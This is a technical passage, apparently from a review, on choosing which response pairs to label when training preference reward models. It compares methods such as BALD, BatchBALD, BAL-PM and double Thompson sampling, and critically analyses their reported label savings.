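The online methods differ from the offline method in two ways besides timing. The training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats the other response, minus one half. With this signal, the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal in the online methods but not the offline one. The online methods also trained Gemma on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, whereas the offline method used random pairs. Neither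 change needs extra labels or affects which pairs the labeller sees.

The gap between the two online curves comes closest to measuring the effect of selection. The reward head also changes, from a linear one to a network with two hidden layers, but this probably matters little, because Asghari and colleagues report that the larger head did not improve the other methods. Gemma also trains directly on the pair sent to the labeller, along with other pairs, so selecting more contrasting responses could help Gemma even if their labels improved the reward model no more than other labels would.

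Asghari and colleagues don't report how many labels were saved between the two online curves. They write that all three alternatives did much better than offline training, so a substantial part of the tenfold gain must come from changes other than selection. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that the online and periodic versions helped but did not close the gap. Selection therefore seems to have saved some labels, but certainly less than the 90% of the headline comparison. The periodic version can't help separate the causes at 20,000 labels, because it is first retrained only after 25,600.

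The 1,000-fold gain that Asghari and colleagues project for a million labels is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of the offline method and the variance rule, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted for each method. If the variance rule has exponent b₁ and offline training has b₂, the number of offline labels equivalent to n selected ones grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂). Gains of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million imply that b₁/b₂ is about 2.2. Starting from the same tenfold gain, a ratio of 2.0 would give a 500-fold gain at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.4 would give a 2,400-fold one. The projection also requires the offline curve to keep its shape from 200,000 labels to a billion. And since it compares the complete method with offline training, it gives no estimate of what selection alone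 would save at that scale.

### Uncertainty from a single fitted model

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from one fitted model, which avoids both fine-tuning many models and training 100 heads. It measures how steeply the loss rises when the model's weights change. The labels determine a weight well if a small change to it makes the loss much worse, and poorly if many values give nearly the same loss. The method represents the uncertainty in the weights as a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a linear final layer, the variance of the predicted reward difference is dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the features of the two responses.

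A full matrix for a language model would be far too large, so *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computed it only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. The paper tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem, and on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another model as the simulated labeller. The acquisition function drew one reward model at random from the distribution and took the response it scored highest. It then chose a second response using a criterion that combined a high predicted score with high variance in the probability of winning.

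With 1,400 labels, random selection gave the Pythia reward model an accuracy of 56.1%, averaged over three runs, and five versions of the mixture gave between 57.7% and 59.7%. With 3,500 labels, random selection gave 54.9% and the five versions between 58.7% and 63.5%, but each figure comes from a single run. All five versions beat random selection at both label counts, which is encouraging, but random selection became less accurate with more labels, so chance probably has a large influence on these figures. With 3,500 labels, choosing the rival by variance alone gave the lowest accuracy of the five versions and choosing it by predicted scores alone gave the highest, so little of the gain over random selection can be due to the variance criterion.

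*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses subspace filtering, which tracks uncertainty in the network's weights along only a small number of directions, typically 200. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, a procedure for revising estimates as new measurements arrive, updates a normal distribution over those directions. This avoids retraining on all the earlier labels, and one can draw as many reward models from the distribution as needed. The main tests covered 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and mazes, with 60 labels per task. Further tests used images and recordings of real robots. None of the tests used a language model, and the researchers consider it unclear whether the method would work for reward models of that size.

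On the control tasks, subspace filtering matched or outperformed ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and a sampling method. This held even with randomly chosen pairs, so part of its advantage came from fitting the reward model better, not from choosing better pairs to label. The experiments compared three acquisition functions: ensemble disagreement, the entropy of the prediction and information gain. Information gain was the only one for which all five ways of estimating uncertainty did at least as well as random selection.

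## Information gain (BALD) and the problem of repetitive batches

Ensemble variance measures how far apart the members' predictions are, while information gain measures how much a label is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, selects the pair with the largest information gain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) named the rule in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* and gave a formula that makes information gain quick to compute.

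### What BALD measures

The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the first response wins with probability p, the entropy of the label is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at p = 0.5. The nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues use entropy to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. Before a pair is labeled, several reward models are plausible, and their probability distribution has some entropy. The label makes some of these models more plausible than others, which should lower the entropy. The best pair to label is the one expected to lower it most.

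The running example with responses A to F is small enough to calculate this directly. Four equally plausible members have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Members 1 and 3 give C a 0.95 chance of beating D, and members 2 and 4 give it 0.05. If the labeller picks C, Bayes' rule raises the probability of members 1 and 3 from 0.25 to 0.476 each and lowers that of members 2 and 4 to 0.024 each. The entropy falls by 0.50 nats to 0.88. If the labeller picks D, members 2 and 4 become the more probable ones and the entropy falls by the same amount, so the expected fall is also 0.50 nats.

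For a real reward model this route is impractical. Nobody can easily compute the entropy of a distribution over millions of parameters, and each possible answer to each pair would need its own update. For the 92,858 Reddit pairs that is 185,716 updates per round. Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by noting that the expected fall equals the mutual information between the parameters and the label. Mutual information is symmetric: the label reveals as much about the parameters, on average, as the parameters reveal about the label. The same number therefore follows from the entropies of the label alone:

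BALD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. We can compute both from only the probabilities p_k that the ensemble has already predicted.

| Pair | Entropy of the mean prediction | Mean entropy of the members | BALD |
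|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| C–D | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| E–F | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The value for C–D matches the direct calculation. Uncertainty sampling uses only the first column of numbers.

Houlsby and colleagues also extended BALD to preferences. They model the reward function with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of unknown functions, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Learning preferences then becomes a problem of classifying pairs, so any method for choosing which inputs to label also works for choosing pairs. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of a cumulative normal curve.

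BALD values information about any parameter equally, even if that parameter hardly affects the predictions that matter. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of how people correct a computer's outlines of objects in images, treats gaining information, predicting better and saving human work as three separate goals. These goals can easily diverge in a reward head with millions of weights, many of which may matter only for unusual responses. A label that greatly reduces uncertainty about those weights has a high BALD score but little practical use.

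### Where BALD and ensemble variance disagree

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that the variance of the predictions is, up to a constant, the leading term when one expands mutual information as a series. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy itself and get a version in which each outcome's variance is divided by its average probability. With two outcomes, it becomes

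BALD ≈ V / (2 p̄(1 − p̄))

where V is the ensemble variance. The reason is that the entropy curve bends downwards, so the average of the members' entropies lies below the entropy of their average. The gap is roughly half the curvature times the variance, and the curvature at p̄ is 1 / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

A–B, C–D and E–F all have a mean prediction of 0.5, so the denominator is the same for each and the two rules rank them identically. The rules can disagree when the means differ. Take two pairs, each scored by two members:

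| Members' probabilities | Mean | Ensemble variance | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 and 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0064 | 0.040 |

Ensemble variance ranks the first pair higher, while BALD scores the second twice as high as the first. The ensemble members disagree more about the reward difference in the second pair, where their predictions are 2.4 apart, than in the first, where they are 0.8 apart. The variance doesn't reflect this because it can never exceed p̄(1 − p̄), which is small when p̄ is near 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression.

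The second pair may not be the better one to label, because both members already agree on which response wins and a label would mainly show by how much. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that if the aim is to predict the winner of every pair, a label is more useful where the winner is still in doubt, even if the total uncertainty about the reward difference is smaller. On their view, the first pair is the better choice. The size of the difference matters more when developers use the rewards themselves to train a language model. BALD's ranking also relies on the ensemble being able to tell a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.18, which may be difficult for reward models fitted to only a few hundred labels.

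The approximation is inaccurate when one member's prediction is far from the others. Suppose nine members give a response a probability of 0.01 and the tenth gives it 0.91. The formula yields 0.41 nats, but the true BALD score is 0.24. Toure and Stephens propose a check based on the skewness of the predictions and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. Here the value is 2.4.

The few direct comparisons of the two approaches on preference data don't settle which is better. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement outperformed information gain, though its measure of disagreement counted only the members' votes. In the experiments with subspace filtering, information gain was more dependable. Both papers used simulated control tasks, not language. How well the ensemble members represent the real uncertainty may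 matter more than the choice of formula. Toure and Stephens conclude much the same from tests on medical and other images.

### Why the top-scoring pairs make a poor batch

BALD assumes that the experimenter updates the reward model after every label. This would be very slow with human labellers, because hundreds may be working in parallel and all of them would have to wait for each update. The usual shortcut is to score the pool once and send the highest-scoring pairs to the labellers as a batch.

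The pairs with the highest BALD scores may be informative for the same reason. Suppose the pool also contains C′–D′ and G–H. C′–D′ is so similar to C–D that every member makes the same predictions for both. For G–H, members 1 and 2 predict a reward difference of 1.5 in favour of G, and members 3 and 4 predict the same difference in favour of H. The BALD score is 0.50 for both C–D and C′–D′, and 0.22 for G–H, so the top two pairs are C–D and C′–D′.

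| Batch | Sum of the separate scores | Information from both labels together |
|---|---|---|
| C–D and C′–D′ | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| C–D and G–H | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Labels on C–D and C′–D′ can only help distinguish members 1 and 3 from members 2 and 4, which provides at most 0.69 nats of information however many copies people label. G–H divides the members differently, so its information doesn't overlap with that of C–D. If the experimenter updated the model after the label on C–D, BALD would avoid the copy on its own, because the score of C′–D′ would drop from 0.50 to 0.11 while that of G–H would stay at 0.22.

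In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tripled the training set by adding two copies of every image, with a little noise so that no two were identical. When they selected images in batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection.

Preference data also contain near-copies. The 92,858 Reddit pairs cover only about 14,000 posts, so each post appears in six or seven pairs on average. When Melo and colleagues used BALD to choose batches of 320 pairs, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Some posts appear around ten times in the part of BALD's first batch that they printed.

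### Joint scores and random scores

Kirsch and colleagues proposed BatchBALD, which calculates the information from all the labels in a batch together, as in the last column of the table above. This joint score is the entropy of the joint prediction for the batch minus the members' average entropies, summed over the pairs. A greedy search starts with the single best pair, then repeatedly adds whichever pair raises the joint score most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible joint score. BatchBALD continued to work well on the tripled digits. On the ordinary digits, it needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD.

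The joint entropy is hard to compute because it requires a probability for every combination of labels. Ten preference pairs have 1,024 combinations, and a batch of 320 has about 10⁹⁶. Kirsch and colleagues therefore enumerated the combinations only for roughly the first four images in a batch and estimated the rest by sampling. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) introduces an approximation for large batches that takes less computation. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) presents a method that needs joint probabilities for only two labels at a time. It scores a candidate by how much information its label would give about other labels, rather than about the parameters.

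BatchBALD may have a weakness besides the amount of computation it needs. Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, report that it can confuse epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, which BALD was meant to prevent. They propose working with the predicted probabilities instead of the labels, which also removes the need to enumerate combinations of labels. Another way to score a batch jointly, from optimal experimental design, is to use a determinant.

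A much cheaper idea is to add some randomness to the selection. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, observed that BALD scores go out of date as labels come in. The ranking of the pool at the start of a batch becomes a steadily worse guide to what the ranking would be after further labels, especially near the top. They therefore treat the current scores as rough estimates and draw the batch at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. If s is a candidate's BALD score and r its rank, the three versions are:

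| Rule | Chance of selection is proportional to |
|---|---|
| PowerBALD | s^β |
| SoftmaxBALD | e^(βs) |
| SoftRankBALD | r^(−β) |

The constant β controls how random the selection is. At β = 0, all three rules select pairs at random, and as β grows they approach simply choosing the top scores. The same β produces different amounts of randomness in different rules, however. With β = 1, PowerBALD would pick C–D from the three original pairs 82% of the time and never pick E–F, because it never selects a pair with a score of zero. SoftmaxBALD would pick C–D only 44% of the time and E–F 27% of the time.

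On repeated digits, PowerBALD and SoftRankBALD did almost as well as BatchBALD. They took about 0.2 seconds to select 500 images from 10,000, while BatchBALD took more than eight hours. Their randomness reduces the number of copies in a batch, but they don't detect which candidates resemble one another. If one Reddit post appears in ten high-scoring pairs, it still gets ten chances of selection.

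### BAL-PM

To discourage repetitive batches, Melo and colleagues' Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM) adds a bonus to a pair's BALD score if its prompt differs from the prompts already selected.

The reward models are an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. Each head has two hidden layers, with 2,048 and 256 units. Because the language model never changes, the experimenters compute its features once, before selecting any pairs, and retrain only the heads after each batch. A complete run then takes about a day on one GPU, whatever the size of the language model.

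The bonus also uses these features, which place every prompt at a point in a high-dimensional space where similar prompts should lie close together. The score of a pair with prompt x is

BALD + β [ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, so it is large in sparse regions of the space. n(x) is the number of selected prompts in that neighbourhood. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm, so each additional selected neighbour lowers the score, but by less than the one before. The expression in brackets comes from an estimator of the entropy of the selected prompts' distribution over the feature space, and maximising it spreads the selection out.

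Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and d to 1. The first selected neighbour then lowers a pair's score by 0.01 nats, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. For comparison, 0.01 nats is half the BALD score of the pair to which two members gave probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The bonus therefore matters most among pairs with similar BALD scores, and it can't keep an exceptionally informative pair out of the batch. In the original estimator, d is the number of dimensions of the space, which is in the thousands. Melo and colleagues tuned d instead and found that small values often worked better, so the bonus is better understood as a tuned reward for variety than as a measurement of entropy.

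BAL-PM builds a batch one pair at a time. After each choice it updates the neighbour counts, which takes little computation, but it doesn't update the BALD scores until the whole batch is labelled. It therefore accounts for similar prompts, but not for pairs with quite different prompts that would give the reward model the same information. For example, if the ensemble members disagree about whether people prefer long summaries, a batch might contain fifty unrelated posts that all test this one question.

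### Results on human labels

Melo and colleagues started with 320 labelled pairs from the Reddit pool and added 320 more in each of 75 rounds, so the largest training sets had about 24,000 labels. They ran each method with five random seeds and tested the resulting reward models on 50,719 other Reddit pairs. A second test used 2,284 pairs of news summaries, although all the training labels came from Reddit.

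| Test set | Language model | Plain BALD against random selection | BAL-PM against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 7 billion parameters | No gain | 33% fewer labels |
| Reddit | 70 and 140 billion parameters | No gain | 31–33% fewer labels |
| News | 7 billion parameters | Some gain | 68% fewer labels |

The saving hardly changed between language models of very different sizes, so it doesn't depend on one particular set of features. BAL-PM also did better than PowerBALD, SoftmaxBALD and SoftRankBALD on both test sets. Melo and colleagues tuned β for each of these rules, but the best value for SoftmaxBALD was 10,000, the largest they tried, so a higher value might have improved it further.

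With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a reward model trained on all 92,858. That is 74% fewer labels, but much of the saving arises because later labels add little under any method. If the 33% saving over random selection still held at this level of performance, random selection would have needed only about 36,000 labels.

Melo and colleagues measured performance by average log-likelihood, the mean logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each human choice. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how confident the model was. If everyone prefers one response, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 and one that gives it 0.6 scores about −0.5, though both are right. A method could therefore reach a given log-likelihood with fewer labels by producing better-calibrated probabilities, without picking the preferred response more often. Melo and colleagues argue that a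 higher log-likelihood leads to better language models, and support this with a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are single numbers. They did not train a language model with any of the reward models.

The savings also exclude validation labels. The experimenters used a validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs, more than the largest training set, to decide when to stop training the heads. All the methods used this set, so the comparison between them is fair, but someone starting without labels would have to pay for a validation set too. Saving 8,000 of 24,000 training labels is a 33% saving, but only 14% if the validation labels are counted. A much smaller validation set would probably have been enough, so the figure for a new project should lie between the two. The experimenters also used the validation labels to tune the bonus, though performance stayed good when β was ten times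 larger or smaller.

### Diversity or information?

BAL-PM improves on random selection by choosing informative pairs and avoiding repeated prompts. Avoiding repetition requires no ensemble or uncertainty estimate, so if it accounts for most of the label savings, a simpler method could save nearly as many labels.

The prompt counts suggest that it could be a lot. For most of the training, every prompt in a BAL-PM batch was distinct, and the number of different posts with at least one label grew much faster than under random selection. A random batch of 320 contains few repeats, but random selection keeps returning to posts from earlier rounds. If every post had the same number of pairs, random selection would need about 11,100 labels to cover 8,000 of the 14,000 posts. A rule that never repeated a post would need 8,000, or 28% fewer. That would be a label saving of 28% only if second labels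 on a post were worthless, but they have some value because they concern different summaries. Still, 28% is close enough to 33% that such a rule is an obvious baseline, and Melo and colleagues did not include it.

Ablations of BAL-PM, which removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, provide evidence that information gain also contributes. Without the BALD term, the method chose prompts purely for their variety and did clearly worse than the full version. Removing the variety bonus instead left plain BALD, which gained nothing on Reddit. A third version kept the bonus but replaced BALD with the entropy of the averaged prediction, as in uncertainty sampling, and it also did much worse than the full method. Since only the measure of uncertainty changed, that must explain the difference.

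These results show that each part helps when the other is present. They don't show how much of the 33% each part contributes, because Melo and colleagues published them as curves and gave no label saving for the reduced versions. The bonus's relative influence was greatest in the early rounds, when most of the feature space was still empty and the heads had few labels from which to estimate uncertainty. It then fell and levelled off.

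The method of measuring variety also mattered on Reddit, where an estimator that looks for neighbours in the whole pool needed about 20% fewer labels than a simpler one that looks only among the selected prompts. When only a few prompts have been selected, the simpler estimator has too little data and can mistake a crowded region for a sparse one. The two did equally well on the news summaries.

Melo and colleagues also tried several other rules, none of which matched BAL-PM:

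| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty from dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | Best of the additional rules |
| Pairs with extremely high or low predicted rewards | Mixed |
| Prompts similar to those already selected | Poor |
| Text that the language model finds easy to predict | Poor |

Adding the variety bonus improved both the dropout rule and the rule based on extreme rewards. The benefit of avoiding repeated prompts is therefore not specific to BALD and may extend to other acquisition functions that score pairs one by one.

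Melo and colleagues believe that repetition also explains earlier failures of active selection on these summaries. This explanation fits their own BALD runs well. It fits Gleave and Irving's null result less well, because that experiment labelled the best of every 16 randomly drawn pairs, which would have kept out many repeats. Repetition also doesn't fully explain the news results, where plain BALD beat random selection despite its repetitive batches. Random selection may have an advantage on the Reddit test set that it loses on news, because it draws training pairs in the same proportions as the Reddit test pairs.

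The size of the saving probably depends on how repetitive the pool is, as it did in Clarke's experiment with copied CartPole pairs. In a pool where every prompt appears once, the bonus could only influence the choice among different prompts on similar subjects. It might even do harm if the pool contains meaningless prompts. Melo and colleagues warn that these could be scattered across the feature space, where they would look rare and receive a large bonus.

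No independent replication of BAL-PM on human labels seems to have appeared. The closest newer test, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), compared eight ways of selecting pairs, including BatchBALD but not BAL-PM. It used a simulated labeller, prompts from two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Each round offered 22,500 candidate pairs from 500 prompts, and batches ranged from 125 to 1,000 pairs. Two rules from optimal experimental design did best over five seeds, while BatchBALD and the other rules gave less stable results.

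This result is disappointing because BatchBALD accounts for overlap between labels and so should have coped with large batches. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may do worse because it has to represent uncertainty about every layer of the reward model, whereas their preferred rules consider only the last one. The two approaches are otherwise closely related. If uncertainty about the last layer's weights follows a normal distribution, the distribution's entropy depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix, and the batch expected to reduce this entropy most is also the one a determinant-based design would choose.

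## Double Thompson sampling

BALD and ensemble variance both choose C–D in the running example, the two worst responses. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on the likely winners instead, by comparing responses that different members rank first. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw one member of the ensemble at random and take the response to which it gives the highest reward.
2. Draw a member again and take its top response.
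3. If this is the same response as before, repeat step 2 until a different one comes up.
4. After K failed attempts, pick the second response at random from the others.

In the example, members 1 and 3 rank A first, and members 2 and 4 rank B first. After the first draw selects A or B, each further draw has an even chance of selecting the other, so the algorithm compares A with B. With K = 30, the value Dwaracherla and colleagues used, it would reach step 4 about once in a billion prompts. The members could disagree far more about C and D without changing this choice, as long as none ranked either response first.

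A response's chance of being picked first equals the share of ensemble members that rank it first. If the ensemble represents uncertainty well, this is roughly the probability that the response is the best. If nine of ten members rank one response first and the tenth ranks another first, the algorithm still compares the two about 96% of the time. Once all ten members rank the same response first, every redraw returns that response, so the algorithm pairs it with a random other one.

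### Duelling bandits and regret

Double Thompson sampling comes from the duelling-bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly shows a user two options from a fixed set and observes which one the user prefers. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) aimed to find the best option while showing users as few bad ones as possible. In one of their tests, the options were ways of ranking search results, where a poor ranking makes it harder for users to find what they need.

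Regret measures this cost. Let ζ be the share of the other options that an option beats, where beating means that users prefer it more than half the time, and let ζ* be the highest such share. The regret after T comparisons is the expected value of

R(T) = Σ [ζ* − (ζ₁ + ζ₂) / 2]

where the sum runs over the comparisons, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ belong to the two options shown. Suppose that people's true ranking of the six responses in the example is A, B, E, F, C, D. Then ζ is 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. Comparing A with B adds 0.1 to the regret, and comparing C with D adds 0.9.

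Comparing the winner, A, with itself adds no regret, so an algorithm with low regret must eventually pair A with itself. This comparison provides no information, but little is needed by then. Wu and Liu made their two draws independent partly to allow such pairs. The language-model version redraws when both draws select the same response, because labeling two copies of it would waste a label.

The original algorithm also keeps a separate probability distribution for every pair of options, based on how often each has beaten the other. It draws a random value for every pair and takes the option that wins the most comparisons in that draw. It then draws again to choose the option with the best chance against the first. It uses confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to be the overall winner and opponents that almost certainly beat the first candidate. Wu and Liu proved that the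 regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons once that number is large, so the main term of their bound only doubles between a thousand comparisons and a million. In simulations with five ways of ranking search results, one of which beat all the others, their algorithm had less regret than nine earlier ones.

This guarantee doesn't apply to language models. Each prompt gets only one label, so the learner can't estimate every pair of responses to that prompt separately. It needs a reward model to generalize from one prompt to others.

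Ties are a problem in both settings. The original algorithm breaks them at random, so its regret grows with the number of joint winners, according to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018). A language model often writes several equally good answers to a prompt. If two of them say the same thing in different words, the members may give them almost equal rewards but disagree about which is better. Double Thompson sampling would then compare them, although the label would be as uninformative as one on E–F. Ensemble variance would skip that pair because it depends on the size of the members' disagreement, which is small here.

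Most developers who pay people for labels also don't need low regret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish learning from users from learning from paid labellers. When ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, both should be good, because the user wanted help. A paid labeller can read two bad answers without harm, so only the quality of the final model matters. Liu and colleagues note that double Thompson sampling suits learning from users, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated it for learning from paid labellers.

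Minimizing regret is a different aim from learning an accurate reward for every response. A learner can confidently identify A as the best response without determining whether C is better than D, and comparing C with D would add to its regret. Double Thompson sampling may therefore produce a reward model that is reliable among good responses but not among bad ones.

### The experiment with Gemini Nano

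Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google. Each round began with 32 prompts drawn at random from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, the selection rule picked two, and a simulated labeller chose between them. For the rules that need an ensemble, the reward model consisted of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's features, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. After each round, the researchers trained the reward model further on samples from the latest 3,200 labels and discarded older ones.

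The measure of progress was the win rate on 2,048 new prompts. Gemini Nano again wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated labeller prefers this response to a single ordinary sample from Gemini Nano. All results are averages over five random seeds.

Besides double Thompson sampling, they tested passive sampling, ensemble variance and Boltzmann selection. The last uses a single reward model with no estimate of uncertainty. It draws two different responses at random, and the chance of drawing response i is

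q_i = e^(r_i / τ) / Σ e^(r_j / τ)

where r_i is its predicted reward and the sum runs over all the candidates. The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours high rewards. At a very low temperature, the two responses with the highest predicted rewards almost always win, and at a very high one all responses are about equally likely.

The four rules behave differently on the example with responses A to F. For Boltzmann selection, the table uses the average of the four members' rewards as the single reward model.

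| Rule | Pair selected in the example |
|---|---|
| Passive sampling | Any of the 15 pairs, so A–B 7% of the time |
| Boltzmann selection, τ = 1 | A–B 56% of the time, C–D almost never |
| Ensemble variance | C–D |
| Double Thompson sampling | A–B |

Double Thompson sampling achieved the highest win rates. It needed about 90% fewer labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. The saving seemed to grow with the number of labels, though Dwaracherla and colleagues don't consider their plots conclusive. Adding heads improved the results up to about ten heads, after which the gains were marginal.

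Boltzmann selection worked best at low temperatures, and at very high temperatures it did about as well as passive sampling. Favouring responses with high predicted rewards therefore helps even without an estimate of uncertainty. But double Thompson sampling did much better than the best Boltzmann version. Merely having ten heads probably explains little of this advantage, because a single head predicted individual labels about as well.

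The two rules choose the same pair in the example at low temperatures, but they would differ if every member gave E a reward of 2.5. E would then have the same average as A and B, and Boltzmann selection would draw all three equally often. Double Thompson sampling would still compare only A with B, because some members rank A first, others rank B first, and none ranks E first.

Without uncertainty estimates, a learner can also get stuck on a mistake. Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked reward models' predictions for two responses to one prompt. The simulated labeller preferred the first response 57.5% of the time, but the model trained with Boltzmann selection ended up favouring the second. The model trained with double Thompson sampling also favoured the second at times, but its range of uncertainty always included the correct answer, and it eventually recovered. This is only an illustration,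 since they chose a single prompt and the labeller was nearly undecided.

### Why ensemble variance fell behind

Ensemble variance did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that ensemble variance gathers information whether or not that helps find good responses. For example, it may keep refining the reward estimate for a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor, as it would with C and D.

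This explanation fits the timing. At first, the reward model can't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so almost any informative label helps. Later, the win rate depends on distinguishing among the best few of 100 candidates, and a label on two poor responses contributes little to that. A random pair rarely helps either, because only one pair in 495 consists of two of a prompt's five best responses. A large saving over passive sampling is therefore plausible.

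Dwaracherla and colleagues did not test their explanation directly. One test would be to measure each reward model's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs. If the explanation is right, the model trained on high-variance pairs should be at least as accurate as the one trained with double Thompson sampling, despite its lower win rate. If it were less accurate, the cause would more likely be poor uncertainty estimates or labels too noisy for the model to learn much from.

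### What the simulation favours

The simulated labeller was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, and trained on human choices. It matched about 75% of held-out human choices. To label a pair, it converted the two rewards into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and sampled the label from that probability.

These labels were realistically noisy. When asked twice about the same pair, the labeller gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average, near the bottom of the 60% to 75% range that Melo and colleagues give for agreement between people. But the noise exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner assumes. Under this model, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to G, then 69% must prefer A to G. Real preferences need not follow this rule, and a majority may even prefer G to A. The learner's predictions would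 then be wrong for pairs that nobody has compared, and there might be no single best response. The original algorithm of Wu and Liu handles such cycles because it treats every pair separately and looks for the option that beats the most others.

The same simulated labeller also judged the final responses, and no people checked the results. A response can therefore count as better just because it matches a quirk of that model, and a rule that searches for top-scoring responses is well suited to finding such quirks.

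The win rate also suits double Thompson sampling because it depends only on which of the 100 candidates the reward model ranks first, and the rule chooses labels that inform nearly the same decision. A developer might instead want a reward model that recognises harmful or badly wrong answers, and then errors on poor responses could matter a great deal. Such errors would hardly affect this win rate, so the experiment can't show whether double Thompson sampling also saves labels for other uses of a reward model.

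Discarding old labels may also have exaggerated the saving. With about 3,000 labels, the double Thompson run could still train on all of them. By 30,000 labels, the passive run had discarded almost 90% of its data, although those labels had already influenced the reward model. If it had kept them, it might have reached the same win rate with fewer than 30,000. All the curves also levelled off, and on the nearly flat parts a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels.

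The label count also excludes the labels used for tuning. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths for the heads' weights and numbers of training steps, and kept the settings that performed best. Such trials are cheap with a simulated labeller, but with human labellers someone would have to pay for the extra labels or find good settings another way.

### When the language model is trained too

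In this experiment, the reward model only selected among responses that Gemini Nano could already generate. This makes the comparison between selection rules cleaner, since nothing else changed from round to round, but it also limits how much additional labels can improve the results. Liu and colleagues reproduced this setup with another model and found that the results stopped improving once the reward model converged.

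They also compared selection rules while training the language model, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used an ensemble of 20 heads to choose the pairs from 20 candidate summaries per post. They tested double Thompson sampling, ensemble variance (here calculated from the predicted reward differences) and a mixture of the two. The mixture draws one ensemble member, takes its top response and pairs it with the response that gives the largest variance in the predicted probability of winning. In the example with responses A to F, it also chooses A–B, because the variance is 0.053 for that pair and below 0.006 for any other pair that includes A or B.

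| Rule | Quality of the summaries shown during training | Quality of the trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| Mixture | Middle | Best |
| Ensemble variance | Worst | Middle |

The first column measures something close to regret, so double Thompson sampling did well at the task it was designed for, but it was the least efficient of the three at improving the final model. Liu and colleagues argue that it always compares two responses of similarly high quality, which yields less information and makes the DPO updates smaller. The mixture's success suggests that having one strong response in each pair helps, but having two does not necessarily help.

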